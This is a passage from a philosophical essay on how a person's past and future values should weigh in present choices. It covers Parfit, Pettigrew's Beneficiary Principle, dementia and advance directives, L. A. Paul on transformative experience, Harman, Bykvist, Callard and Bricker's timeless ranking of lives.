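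Suppose that in middle age he does ask. Parfit thinks his wife could reasonably believe that this man can't release her from her promise. As Pettigrew explains, Parfit holds that the person who received a promise can cancel it only if they are still closely connected to their earlier self in beliefs, memories and other mental states.

*Parfit and the Russians* (1989), a paper on the example, argues that things are more complex than Parfit thinks and that his view would be harder to live by than he allows. One difficulty is that the wife will have changed too. If a big enough change stops her husband from releasing her, a similar change in her might free her from a promise her younger self made.

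Even if the promise binds her, her husband may still have no reason to follow his old ideals. Suppose instead that a young landlord who despises the poor makes his wife promise never to let him give away any of his land, and that by middle age he has come to pity his tenants. Hardly anyone would want her to hold him to it. Much of our sympathy for the young socialist probably comes from our sympathy for the peasants.

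Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, adds that it is unclear whose autonomy such an arrangement protects. If each self has its own autonomy, the nobleman has reduced his older self's by taking away an option. If autonomy belongs to the whole person, he may just have directed his own life.

### Pettigrew's Beneficiary Principle

A past self might have a claim even if nobody promised it anything. Pettigrew argues for this from a case involving two people. Roshni's grandmother worked long hours at manual jobs to put Roshni's mother through school. Later she gave up painting and country walks to teach Roshni poetry, music and mathematics. She has just died. Roshni is leaning slightly against going to university, although she knows that her grandmother wanted her to go. The argument runs as follows:

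1. It is reasonable to want to do good to someone who made sacrifices for your benefit.
2. You can still do good to someone who has died, by bringing about something she valued throughout her life, provided there was nothing wrong with valuing it.
3. So Roshni may give her grandmother's wish some weight, even enough to tip the decision.
4. A person's past selves can also make sacrifices that benefit her present self. Blandine's did when they stayed in to practise and study while her friends went out.
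5. So Blandine may give their values some weight.
6. Someone who has justly benefited from another's sacrifice isn't just permitted to give weight to that person's preferences, but obliged to.
7. So Blandine is obliged to give some weight to the values of her past selves.

The fifth step is enough to refute Brandt. The last two steps give what Pettigrew calls the Beneficiary Principle. The principle doesn't require Blandine to join the band, since her other selves' values may outweigh the musician's. The obligation is stronger, and the minimum weight greater, if the sacrifice was large, but the obligation is weaker if she couldn't refuse the benefit. The benefit must also be just. Pettigrew imagines parents who take second jobs to send their daughter to an expensive school, where she acquires an accent and contacts that help her in a society full of class prejudice. He thinks she has no obligation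 to give weight to their preferences, because her advantage is unfair.

One objection to the fourth step is that Roshni's grandmother kept her values until she died, whereas Blandine dropped hers. Pettigrew replies that we can think of a person as a group of successive selves. On that view, Blandine's younger self, the musician, kept her values until she stopped existing, as the grandmother did. But someone who thinks of Blandine as a single woman who changed her mind can reasonably reject the comparison.

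Libertarians object to the sixth step. Robert Nozick, criticising a similar principle, said that nobody may give you a book and then grab money from you to pay for it. Pettigrew answers that Nozick already accepts some obligations that people never agreed to, because he expects them to respect property that others acquired without their consent. An obligation can also be real even if nobody may enforce it.

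Pettigrew still needs a case in which people must consider preferences that they have no other reason to share. He imagines a group in which only one member at a time can make decisions, perhaps because a kidnapper has arranged it that way. Whoever has the power should surely take the others' wishes into account. But Pettigrew notes that this duty comes from having power over the others, not from anything they sacrificed. If it extends to past selves, it covers the idle ones as well as the hard-working ones. And unlike past selves, the other members have to live with each decision.

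Another possible objection is that the principle rewards moral blackmail. Some people do favours to put others in their debt, for example because they want a romantic relationship in return. Pettigrew says that they are investing, not making a sacrifice. On his definition, someone makes a sacrifice only if she doesn't expect compensation and wouldn't receive any even if things went as she intended. So Roshni's grandmother made a sacrifice if she taught Roshni so that she could go to university if she wished, but not if the aim was for her to go.

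This excludes the blackmailers, but also many of the past selves who seemed to have a claim. If Blandine practised in order to become a musician, she was investing by the same test. Pettigrew suggests that we might instead imagine she studied to put her later self in a strong position to choose. But if she did, she wanted her later self to be free to choose, and it would be odd to honour her by favouring the band. The dying author's earlier selves worked for fame, so they were probably investing too. The principle therefore works best for past selves who weren't trying to decide anything for later ones.

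### Whether anyone can benefit a past self

In *Prudence and past selves*, Dorsey (2018) argues that a person can benefit her past selves in at least two ways. For some of the goods that make up her welfare, she may reasonably care more about the present and future than about the past. But the success or failure of a long-term project gives her equally good reasons whether the project is past, present or future.

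Kauppinen (2020), in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, uses an example from the philosopher Arthur Danto to explain how we might benefit someone in the past, even though nothing we do now can change what happened. In 1618, even someone who knew everything that was happening couldn't have known that the Thirty Years War had begun, because that depended on what happened afterwards. Similarly, a writer's last decision may determine whether he spent his forties writing a book that made him famous or one that nobody ever read.

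As Kauppinen summarises it, Dorsey's argument for caring about values we have given up is based on cooperation. I expect my future self to help carry out my present projects, so I owe the same help to my past self's projects. Ruth at 60, for example, hopes she will still keep the feasts at 80. By Dorsey's reasoning, she can't consistently expect this while ignoring everything she worked for at 25.

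Kauppinen thinks the argument faces a dilemma. If a person's selves are like separate people, the argument may show what those selves owe one another, but not what is rational or in her own interest. If they are parts of one life, her past is her concern without any bargain. Kauppinen prefers the second view.

Kauppinen argues that a past effort isn't a sunk cost if you can still change its value, though caring about it can look like the sunk cost fallacy. That fallacy is the mistake of continuing with something only because you have already put money or effort into it. Suppose you buy a concert ticket for $120, and then someone gives you a ticket to see a band you like more on the same night. Kauppinen accepts that it would be foolish to go to the first concert just to avoid wasting the money, because nothing you do now can make the $120 better spent.

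Kauppinen gives the example of Kathy, a biologist who has spent nine years on a successful campaign against a genetically modified corn that harms cattle. The company that sells the corn offers her a superb laboratory, but if she accepts, the company will quickly reverse what she achieved. Kauppinen thinks she has a self-interested reason to refuse, even if a pill would make her forget the campaign.

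Kathy's reason is plausible, but presumably she still cares about cattle. If she had good reason to conclude that the corn was harmless after all, the collapse of her campaign would seem much less of a loss to her. Kauppinen's own account supports this, because he ties the value of past efforts to a person's excellence as an agent who pursues long-term aims and responds to reasons. Someone who presses on with an aim she has good reason to reject hardly shows that excellence. So the argument gives more support to counting past efforts that still serve something a person values than to counting values she has given up.

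### When dementia changes what someone values

Ruth and Blandine can reconsider their old values, but people with dementia may no longer understand theirs, and others have to decide for them. Franklin-Hall describes Mr Amato, who is reasonably content in a care home and walks around half undressed. He doesn't mind, but he used to consider privacy and propriety essential to living with dignity. Ms Bell, who has fairly advanced dementia, gets real joy from giving neighbours the heirlooms she once wanted to keep in the family.

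Rebecca Dresser holds that what is good for such patients depends on their present capacities. She calls it "nonsense" to claim that dignity and privacy affect the well-being of many people with severe mental impairments. On her view, if Mr Amato can no longer take an interest in propriety, his former sense of it does not affect what is good for him.

Ronald Dworkin disagreed. He distinguished experiential interests, such as having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, from critical interests, which are in things people think make a life genuinely better, such as achievements and ideals. As long as someone has a view of what makes her life as a whole good, that view helps determine her critical interests. Once she no longer has one, Dworkin thought, others should go by the view she used to have.

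The two positions conflict most sharply over advance directives, instructions people leave about their medical care in case they become unable to decide for themselves. Suppose a woman wrote that if she ever had severe dementia, doctors shouldn't treat her for pneumonia. She now has both, and she enjoys her days. Dworkin's position favours following her instructions, while Dresser's favours treating her.

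Agnieszka Jaworska thinks that Dworkin turns to a patient's past values too soon. She first argued that a patient's present outlook takes priority if the patient still values particular things, even if she has no view of her life as a whole. In later work, Jaworska required only that the patient can still care about something in a sustained way.

Franklin-Hall finds that Jaworska's view has strange results. Suppose that at 85 Ms Bell has stopped caring about the heirlooms but still cares about making people happy. On this view, her old wish to keep them in the family is irrelevant. By 88 she can't care about anything, so the old wish counts again. It is hard to believe that keeping the heirlooms in the family could stop being good for her for three years and then become good again.

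He proposes the Revision Model, which considers each value separately. A person's current values normally replace her earlier ones because they are her latest conclusions about what matters, and it makes sense to ask her why she changed her mind. This holds even if she drifted away from a value without deciding to. But if Ms Bell can no longer understand why the heirlooms mattered, she never revised that value. Franklin-Hall quotes the philosopher Dennis McKerlie: "the disease changed her mind." In that case, her old wish still counts alongside her present pleasure in giving.

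| View | When earlier values count | What matters if Ms Bell enjoys giving but can't understand her old wish |
|---|---|---|
| Dresser | Never, if she can no longer take an interest in them | Her pleasure in giving |
| Dworkin | Once she has no view of her life as a whole | Her old wish, if she has reached that point, and her enjoyment |
| Jaworska | Once she can't care about anything | Her present concern for others |
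| Revision Model | Whenever she has lost the ability to reconsider that particular value | Both |

Don, a contented father, once wanted to stay a bachelor for life. He now finds that wish quite alien, but he can still see what attracted him to a life without family responsibilities. Under the Revision Model, that understanding means he has revised his values, so the old ones no longer count.

When a patient's old and new values conflict, Franklin-Hall suggests imagining her as she was just before the dementia began. We suppose that this earlier self can see her present life, and ask what she would want if she were about to take her present self's place. Ms Bell might let most of the heirlooms go and ask her daughter to put two aside. Franklin-Hall admits that this seems to give the earlier self some priority, but only the earlier self could understand both points of view.

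Christine Bryden, who has written about living with dementia, says she finds meaning in the present rather than in past events. Franklin-Hall replies that he is describing what interests people have, not when others may interfere with them. He says his model won't settle the life-and-death cases, which raise further moral and political questions. He rejects Dworkin's apparent assumption that critical interests always outweigh experiential ones, because avoiding long and intense pain can matter more than a small gain for an old ideal.

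A forgotten value can plausibly still matter. If someone destroyed the manuscript of a scholar's last book, many of us would think he had harmed her even if she no longer remembered writing it. Ruth's case is different, because at 60 she can explain exactly why she valued independence. On the Revision Model, independence therefore has no authority over her now. But if dementia took away her understanding of the feasts at 85, her children would still have some reason to hold them.

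### Whether childhood values have a special claim

Everything Ruth later cared about grew in some way out of her childhood values. That explains how she came to hold her later values, but it doesn't show that the earlier ones should overrule them.

It would matter which values a person held first if she had to stick to her earliest plans. According to resolute choice theory, a rational person picks the plan that best serves her current preferences and follows it even if her preferences change. Pettigrew objects that once someone was able to plan her whole life, she could never again rationally act on new preferences. He sees no reason to give "the dead hand of the past" so much control. If Ruth had planned her life at ten, she would have planned to be obedient, and under this theory it would have been irrational for her to rent her own flat at 25.

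The Revision Model doesn't favour childhood values either. An adult can usually understand what she cared about as a child, but a child has only a faint grasp of many things adults care about. So Ruth at 25 can give reasons for having given up obedience. It would also be hard to say which childhood values should take priority, since children's rankings of values can shift within months.

Pettigrew also raises the possibility that a person should go by the values she holds for longest, which need not be her first. Suppose that Ruth valued obedience from age 5 to 18, independence from 18 to 45, and tradition since then. On this view, at 60 she should go by independence, which she held for 27 years, rather than tradition, which she has held for 15. After she turns 72, she will have held tradition for longer, so she should go by that instead, even if she has learned nothing new.

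Bricker points out that the strength of a preference matters as well as how long someone held it. Franklin-Hall has a more basic objection to counting years. He imagines a permanently unconscious man who had long wanted others to prolong his life no matter what, but who changed his mind last year. If longer-held desires count for more, his doctors should follow the wish he gave up.

How long a person has held a value matters more if she still holds it. Franklin-Hall argues that someone who has spent many years valuing philosophy has new reasons to go on valuing it, even if she had no conclusive reason at the start to prefer it to history. By 45, Ruth had built her friendships, work and habits around independence, so she had more reason to hesitate before giving it up than she had at 19. If she has also cared about honesty since childhood, she has the same kind of reason to keep it, but because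 she has lived by it for decades, not because it came first.

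## Whether values a person will come to hold count now

At 25, Ruth is still decades from coming to love tradition, but many of her decisions will affect how well she can live by it. If she moves abroad and loses touch with her family, she will have nobody to invite to the feasts when she is 60. Her choices at 25 can make life harder for the woman of 60 but not for the girl who valued obedience, so the older woman's values seem to have a better claim to count now.

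### Future tastes and future ideals

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that a person who will have a reason to do something already has a reason to prepare for it. Someone who will need Italian next spring has a reason to start lessons now, even if she doesn't feel like it. By this argument, if Ruth will have a reason at 60 to keep the feasts, she has a reason at 25 to stay in touch with her cousins.

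Nagel argued against Humeans, who hold that people have reasons to do only what fulfils their current desires. He described someone who wants to eat a persimmon tomorrow, although the desire won't last. Nagel thought this clearly irrational, but on the Humean view the desire should give the person a reason, because it is current. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* (2002) explains that Humeans can't just ignore current desires about the future, because they need them to explain prudence. On their view, people save for old age because they now want to be comfortable then. The paper argues that Humeans can account for both the persimmon case and prudence.

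Parfit also thought that theories based on desires can't explain why future reasons have authority now. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, thinks Parfit was only partly right, because future reasons have this authority sometimes but not always. Parfit made an exception for ideals. He discussed Nagel's example of a young man who values spontaneity and risk but expects to value security, status and wealth at 35. If the man were merely going to prefer quiet holidays to noisy ones, he would be foolish not to allow for it. But Parfit thought that if the man finds it contemptible to care about status, he needn't promote this ideal just because he will one day hold it.

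Parfit's distinction explains why Ruth, at 25, needn't serve a later ideal that she thinks is worse, but it doesn't help her find out whether it is worse. At 60 she loves her grandmother's recipes and believes that families ought to keep their customs. At 25 she should allow for the love of the recipes as she would for any other taste, but she may reject the belief as a mistake. She would be using her present ideals to reject it, though, and at 60 she could use her later ones to reject independence.

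### What it would be like to have a child

Ruth has sat through the feasts, so she knows roughly what she would be keeping. The philosopher L. A. Paul studies choices in which people don't know even that. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it radically changes what it is like to be that person, for instance by replacing their core preferences. A transformative experience is both. Tasting Vegemite, a salty Australian spread, is usually only epistemically transformative. Personal transformations aren't always for the better. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) notes that war makes some people kinder and others more callous.

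Paul's main example is having a first child. Paul (2015), in *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting*, argues as follows:

1. To choose rationally in the ordinary way, a person has to put at least a rough value on the outcome of each option.
2. When people wonder whether to have a child, the outcome they mostly have in mind is what it would be like for them.
3. Nobody can know what it is like to have a child of her own until she has one.
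4. So nobody can put even a rough value on this outcome beforehand.
5. So nobody can rationally choose to have a child on this basis, or rationally choose to remain childless on it.

For the third step, Paul relies on a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and knows every scientific fact about colour. When she first sees something red, she still learns what red looks like. Until then, she can't tell whether she will find it joyous or frightening, or how strongly she will feel. Paul thinks prospective parents are in the same position. They may have looked after a nephew, but they haven't felt what people feel on first holding their own newborn.

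She also considers rules for choosing when people don't know how likely each outcome is. A cautious diner, for example, can order the dish whose worst outcome is least bad. But he has to know how bad each dish could be, and someone who has never tasted anything like Vegemite doesn't know how bad it could taste to him.

A prospective parent could rely on statistics about other people instead. Paul admits the evidence is mixed, but reads it as suggesting that parents with children at home are on average less satisfied with their lives. If a woman who had always expected a child to make her happy followed this evidence, she would have to remain childless. Paul finds this bizarre because the woman's own feelings would play no part in the decision.

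She rules out rational transformative choices only on what she sees as our culture's model of rational choice, as Bykvist and Stefánsson (2017) point out in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice*. Her argument doesn't apply to people in the past who had children because they needed an heir or more hands on the farm.

Many philosophers reject the third step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports the suggestion that someone who has helped raise a much younger sibling knows a good deal about what parenthood is like. Paul replies that having a child may not be transformative for such a person.

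The fourth step is easier to attack. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a box that gives everyone who looks into it a good experience that nobody can describe. A person who has never looked inside can still rationally decide to look, because she can know that an experience will be good without knowing what it is like. Parents' reports vary much more than the reports of people who look into the box, but someone can choose rationally between uncertain outcomes if she has some idea of how good or bad they might be and how likely each is. The statistician Andrew Gelman argued in 2013 that people can decide rationally whether to try for a child, and says in *My thoughts on L. A. Paul’s “Transformative Experience”* (2025) that he hasn't changed his mind.

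Sarah Moss defends Paul by arguing that such statistics may not give a person knowledge about her own case. Suppose that half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might decline one doesn't know that she has a 50% chance of calling it miraculous. So she has good reason to be careful about which mothers she compares herself with. However, people often make reasonable decisions, such as buying insurance, from estimates that fall short of knowledge.

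Paul also replies that big personal choices should be authentic. A person should decide by the value she herself gives an experience, not by the value others have given it. Many people seem to agree. Oktar and Lombrozo (2022) asked people to choose between a partner who felt right and one who was a better match according to a method they were told was accurate. Most leaned towards the one who felt right. This shows what people want from such choices, but it does not show whether they are wrong to consider what others have found.

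According to the Templeton Foundation, Paul and a colleague, Xie, are surveying expecting parents before and after the birth to see whether they feel afterward that they have learned something profound that they couldn't have learned any other way. If most do, that will support the third step but not the fourth, since parents could learn something profound and still have predicted fairly well how much they would value it.

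These replies don't address the personal half of the transformation. Paul notes that having a child might also change the preferences by which a woman would judge the outcome, so even with a perfect forecast, she wouldn't know which preferences to use. In a talk, *The Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul illustrates a similar problem with an offer to become a vampire. All your friends and relatives have accepted, and they sincerely tell you that it's the best thing ever, but becoming vampires has changed them.

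### Discovery and big decisions

Paul's own solution, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), is that a person should choose by asking whether she wants to discover what the new life would be like and who she would become. She can answer this from her present preferences, without predicting whether she will enjoy the result. She can rationally have the child if she wants to find out, or rationally decline if she would rather keep the life she has.

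But as the philosopher Agnes Callard has pointed out, curiosity gives a person no way to choose between two transformative experiences. A woman deciding between having a child and entering a convent would discover something either way. To prefer one discovery, she has to think that one of the lives is more worth discovering, so she isn't choosing out of curiosity alone.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit had already described such choices in a 2006 essay. She called a decision "big" if it transforms the person who makes it in a way that is hard or impossible to undo. She gave the example of a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become boring like his friends who had them. He eventually had a child, became as boring as they were, and was happy. Before having the child, he would have counted this happiness as part of what was wrong with the outcome.

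Ullmann-Margalit concluded that people can make big decisions reasonably but not rationally, in the sense of picking the best option, because the decision changes the preferences they would use to rank the options. Someone unsure about marriage, for example, can live with her partner first, which makes the change less abrupt and leaves her a way out. This is sensible advice where it applies, but some decisions, such as having a child, can't be tried out first. Gradual change also carries a risk. If Ruth had tried out family life one step at a time, each step might have shifted her values a little, and she would have judged the next step by those shifted values, so she could have ended up embracing tradition without ever having decided to.

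### "I'll be glad I did it"

Parents often tell friends who are undecided about having children, "You'll be glad you did it." Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines arguments of this kind. She once had to choose between working on a paper and going to a movie, and concluded that she should work because she would be glad of it the next day. This seems sensible, but a fourteen-year-old girl could argue in the same way that she should conceive a child now. She would love the child and wouldn't wish that she had waited, yet most people think that she should wait.

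Harman rejects the obvious explanation, that the young mother's gladness would be a mistake. The mother could admit that her life would have gone much better if she had waited and still reasonably prefer things as they are, because otherwise this child wouldn't exist.

Harman traces the mistake to a principle that would make the girl's argument a good one. Under this principle, a person who reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference later, and to be no worse placed to judge by then, should have that preference now. This resembles van Fraassen's Reflection Principle for beliefs. But beliefs always aim at the truth, which doesn't change for a given matter, while what it is reasonable to prefer changes because it depends partly on whom we love. At fourteen, the girl doesn't yet love the child she would have, so she lacks the reason that would make her later preference reasonable.

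On this account, the argument about the paper works because Harman's gladness the next day would suggest that working was the better choice, whereas the girl's gladness would suggest only that she loved her child.

Harman applies the same reasoning to parents deciding whether a deaf baby should have a cochlear implant. As she says, they could reasonably be glad later that they had refused it, because they would love the person their child had become. She also claims that they should choose the implant, but this depends on her view that it is worse to be deaf than to hear, which many disability advocates reject. Her point about the girl doesn't depend on that view.

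Pettigrew tests the reasoning on Deborah, who has decided to have a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone, but she will have a different child. She would much prefer the healthy child. But if she conceives now, she will most likely come to love that child so much that she wouldn't swap it for any other. The table uses invented numbers for how much she values each outcome.

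| | If she conceives now | If she waits |
|---|---|---|
| How she values this outcome today | 2 | 9 |
| How she will value it once she has the child | 10 | 10 |
| How she will then value having had the other child | 4 | 4 |

Deborah will be glad of her choice either way, because in both columns she values the life she chose at 10 and the alternative at 4. Pettigrew thinks she should instead compare how much she will value her life if she conceives now with how much she will value it if she waits. Both are 10, so her future values give her no reason to prefer either option. Her present values clearly favour waiting, so she should wait.

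This gives the right answer, but only because her two possible future selves are equally content. Suppose that caring for a child under such a threat would strengthen the bond, so that the first 10 became a 20. If she simply added the numbers for today and for later, conceiving now would come out ahead, 22 to 19. Pettigrew could reply that future values count for less the further they are from her present ones. Harman's explanation needs no such adjustment, because Deborah doesn't love either child yet, so nothing now offsets the cancer, however strong the later bond would be.

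The two also disagree about simpler choices. Harman accepts the argument about working on the paper, whereas Pettigrew thinks "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning is always deeply mistaken. Harman's more lenient view seems right for a run or an evening's work, because someone who expects to be glad she went for a run has learned something about how good the run will be. But that expectation isn't enough to settle a choice that also changes what she will be glad of.

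Ruth at 25 can predict that if she takes up the old customs, she will be glad she did. Her future gladness, like any later opinion of hers, is evidence for the customs only if it comes from seeing something she can't see now. If she will be glad because she has children raised on the customs and a table full of people she loves, her gladness will be reasonable at 60, but it gives her no reason at 25 to want that life.

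### Choices that people regret either way

Some choices have the opposite effect. Cheragh, another of Pettigrew's characters, has had a novel in mind for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that the book would disappoint her, and she would wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, know that the book would have met them, and wish she had written it.

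Pettigrew thinks such cases pose no special problem. He thinks she should compare how much she would value each life while living it, regardless of whether she would then prefer the other. To show why, he imagines two pills. Pill A makes him love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more. Pill B makes him hate both, but hate chocolate slightly less. He can have pill A followed by sorbet, or pill B followed by chocolate. After pill A he would wish he had the chocolate, while after pill B he wouldn't wish he had the sorbet, but he should obviously choose pill A and enjoy the sorbet.

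Cheragh should therefore write the novel if she would value her life more as its disappointed author than as someone who never tried. Her disappointment would also be at least partly a gain, since it would come from having learned to see faults she had missed, and people who never regret their early work may have stopped improving.

*Prudence for Changing Selves* (Bykvist, 2006) describes a person deciding whether to marry. She knows that she will prefer being unmarried if she marries, and married if she doesn't. Marriage would give her perfectionist ideas about what a marriage should be, and her own would fall short of them. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist, 2007) gives numbers for a case of this type. Positive numbers mean she likes a life as a whole, negative numbers mean she dislikes it, and 0 means she is indifferent.

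| | What she thinks of married life | What she thinks of unmarried life |
|---|---|---|
| If she marries | −2 | 0 |
| If she stays unmarried | 8 | 6 |

Each row contains a preference for the life she doesn't have. Bykvist ignores these preferences, because how she would feel about a life she never leads is irrelevant to how good that life would be for her. He looks only at what she would think of each life while leading it. She would rate her life at −2 if married and at 6 if unmarried, so staying unmarried is better for her, even though she would then think that marriage would have been better still.

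This can conflict with a preference the person would have whichever life she chose. If the 0 in the table were −4, she would prefer married life in both cases. Bykvist would still say that she is better off unmarried, because she would like that life and dislike the other. Dennis McKerlie accepts the general idea that a prudent person creates the future self with the higher well-being. But in *Comments on Krister Bykvist ‘Prudence for Changing Selves’* (2007), he suggests that Bykvist may be giving such comparative preferences no weight. In a later paper, Bykvist replies to a related worry about regret. He argues that a person's rating of her life as a whole already includes any regret she feels, so subtracting more for regret would count it twice.

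Bykvist's answer concerns what would be better for someone, which isn't always what she cares about most. A woman who believes that marriage is sacred could accept that she would be better off unmarried but marry anyway. By itself, his rule also ignores the values a person holds at the time of choosing, so it would favour police work for Aneri, just as adding up her satisfaction did. Pettigrew compares her possible future lives in the same way but also gives weight to her present values, which allows her to turn the police work down.

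### Callard on aspiration

The people in these cases see a change in their values coming and have to decide how to respond. Other people work to change their own values. Garry, for example, set out to appreciate poetry before he could see much in it. In *Aspiration* (2018), Callard argues that a person can rationally work to acquire a new value in this way.

Garry seems to have no good reason to begin. If he already valued poetry for its own sake, he wouldn't need to learn to. If he doesn't, he can only read it for some other reason, such as to impress Harriet, and then he might as well stop once she is impressed. Callard replies that people can act on "proleptic" reasons, which are provisional reasons to pursue something good that they grasp only partly and indirectly. One example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is someone who wants to become a wine connoisseur but has no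 idea at first what to look for in a sip. She can tell that others are noticing something, and she takes a course to learn to notice it too.

Callard thinks this also makes becoming a parent more gradual than Paul suggests. Prospective parents often spend years reading and talking about parenthood and watching their friends' children. By the time they decide, they may have begun to care about some of the things that parents care about.

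The wine student treats her present reasons as a poor first version of better ones and expects her teacher to correct them, which is a way of responding to reasons. A sceptic could say that this only describes how it feels to change, because she already wants to appreciate wine and that desire explains everything she does, just as Giang's wish to be less serious explained why he sought out Gail. But her present desire doesn't fully describe what she is after. If the course taught her only to name grapes and impress her guests, she would feel that she had missed the point, although she couldn't yet say what the point was.

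It is harder to distinguish the woman learning to value wine from a man who joins a sect because he senses something profound in its teachings. He too has only a partial grasp of what he is after, works hard at it and takes his doubts as a sign of how far he still has to go. If a partial grasp is enough to make a change rational, his change is rational too. If it isn't enough because his sect has nothing profound to offer, the difference depends on whether wine and the sect's teachings are worth valuing, and Callard's account needs an independent way to judge that.

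Callard's account therefore does more to justify trying to acquire a value than to justify the value a person ends up with. Garry can reasonably spend a winter on poetry because people he trusts love it and because he can stop if he gets nothing from it. The same is true of most attempts to learn something whose worth the learner can't yet see. But if he comes to love poetry, that doesn't prove he was right to acquire that love, since the man in the sect probably loves its teachings too.

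Ruth at 25 dreads becoming a keeper of customs, so she isn't an aspirant, and her later values give her no proleptic reason to start keeping them. Suppose that at 40 she cooks one of her grandmother's dishes, feels she has been missing something and starts asking her aunt about the rest. She still values independence more, but she now has a reason to keep the next feast and see whether the feeling lasts.

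## How to combine the values of a whole life

At 40, Ruth can try one feast and see how she feels, but some choices can't be tested this way. Suppose that at 25 she must decide whether to move abroad for good, and she expects to love tradition at 60. Either choice will conflict with her values at one of those ages, and it seems arbitrary to decide by the values of one age alone. Perhaps her values at every age should count, in which case she needs a rule for combining them. Economists face the same problem with people whose preferences conflict over time. In *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023) ask which of a person's "multiple selves" has authority.

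Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, describe two tests that economists commonly use. The Pareto criterion counts one option as better than another if some selves prefer it and none object. This gives Ruth no answer, because one self would object whichever option she chose. The other test ranks options by a person's long-run preferences, but it can conflict with what all the selves agree on.

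### Bricker's timeless ranking

Bricker thinks a theory of prudence has to settle conflicts between a person's earlier and later selves. He imagines a man who achieves every goal he set in his youth, then looks back in old age with disgust, convinced that he wasted his best years. The man's life was a success by his early values but a failure by his late ones, and Bricker accepts neither verdict as the whole truth. The man would have been more prudent if he had satisfied both selves, perhaps by turning himself into an old man who could accept the young man's goals, and less prudent if he had satisfied neither.

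To combine the selves, Bricker supposes that at every moment a person gives each life he could lead a number for how much he wants it. The timeless value of a life is the average of these numbers:

timeless value of a life = (the sum of the values he gives it at each time) ÷ (how long he lives)

Bricker divides the sum of a person's ratings of a life by the life's length. His reason is the case of a man with incurable cancer, who can live through a last year of mental and physical decline or end his life before it. The man has always thought such a year worthless. In Bricker's figures, he lives 51 years with that year and 50 without it, and he always rates the longer life at 100 and the shorter at 101. Adding up his ratings favors the longer life, 5,100 to 5,050, although he prefers the shorter one at every moment. Dividing by length gives averages of 100 and 101, which match his preference.

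The combined ranking may differ from every ranking the person ever held, and Bricker admits that it gives an abstract and artificial perspective. Suppose Ruth rates an independent life at 9 for twenty years and at 3 for the next twenty, and a traditional life at 2 and then at 9. The averages are 6 and 5.5, so the independent life ranks slightly higher. But these averages are correct only if she will come to love tradition whatever she does. If she moves abroad and never sees another feast, she may prize independence until she dies, which would change the ratings to be averaged.

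### When a choice creates the preferences that judge it

This is the circularity problem. A person can't simply follow his timeless ranking, because his acts help to decide which ranking he will have.

One response is to call a person's life ideally prudent if no other life he could have led ranks higher by the timeless ranking he ends up with. Bricker rejects this with the example of a pill that would make a man the willing slave of a wicked master. The man would be miserable and would rate his own life below zero, but the pill would also make him prefer whatever actually happens to anything that might have happened. He would therefore rank every other life even lower, and the test would count him as ideally prudent for having swallowed the pill. He also could not use the test when choosing, because he would first have to know which ranking he was going to have.

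Bricker instead compares how well each life would satisfy the person who led it. On his view, a person should choose the life w for which U<sub>w</sub>(w) is highest, where U<sub>w</sub> is the timeless ranking the person would have in life w. This rule puts the slave's life last.

Bricker applies this rule to a would-be philosopher whose only job offer is in the Black Hills of Wyoming, and who would otherwise drive a taxi in New York. He hates the idea of country life, and would go on hating it if he drove the taxi. But if he went to Wyoming, he would soon prefer the country to the city, and he would be far more satisfied than he would have been in New York. Bricker thinks he should go. Bykvist's advice about whether to marry rests on the same reasoning.

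The rule looks much worse when applied to a "complacency pill", which makes whoever takes it completely satisfied with everything that happens afterward. Bricker considers letting all the people a man could have become vote on each life, since most of them would despise drugged contentment. He rejects this because they include someone who made every mistake the man could have made, and he sees no reason to care what they think. He argues instead that such a sharp break in a person's preferences is close to death, so the pill isn't a way for the man himself to become satisfied. He adds that personal identity may come in degrees, and that a full theory would have to allow for this.

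That is hard to reconcile with his advice about Wyoming. If the pill is worse the more it changes a person's preferences, then changing them should also count a little against the move, and Bricker doesn't say how much. Many people would also refuse the pill for the simpler reason that they want their children to be well and their work to be good, and the pill would only stop them minding if these things went badly. Bricker's rule, like Bykvist's, gives no separate weight to what the person cares about at the time of the choice.

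### Rows, columns and the diagonal

Before deciding what Ruth should do, we might ask how good each part of her life is for her. On many theories of well-being, this depends at least partly on her attitudes. Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, sets these attitudes out in a grid, with a row for each time at which the person has them and a column for each time they are about. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, fills in such a grid for someone who lives adventurously when young and quietly when old:

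| | Adventurous youth | Quiet old age |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes of the young self | +10 | −5 |
| Attitudes of the old self | −3 | +7 |

There are three obvious ways to work out how good each period is.

| Method | Youth | Old age |
|---|---|---|
| Rows: everything the person feels at that time | 10 − 5 = 5 | −3 + 7 = 4 |
| Columns: everything she ever feels about that time | 10 − 3 = 7 | −5 + 7 = 2 |
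| Diagonal: what she feels about that time while living it | 10 | 7 |

Youth scores higher on all three, though by different margins. Bykvist defends the diagonal, partly because it gives one answer that doesn't change with the person's age. He also argues that a period can be good for someone only if it appeals to her while she is living it, so later fondness can't make up for indifference at the time. The diagonal still works if she was too young to imagine her old age and is now too old to remember her youth, because it doesn't use the other two corners of the grid, which are then empty.

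He supports this with cases in which the rival methods seem to go wrong. Suppose a woman dislikes her youth (−2) and likes the later life she expects (+2). When she is older, she likes her life (+4) but dislikes her youth more than she did at the time (−4). Each row adds up to zero, so by rows her life hasn't improved, although she went from disliking it to liking it. Adding by columns has a similar problem. If her young self dislikes both periods (−2 and −4) and her old self likes both (+2 and +4), each column adds up to zero, so by columns her life hasn't improved either.

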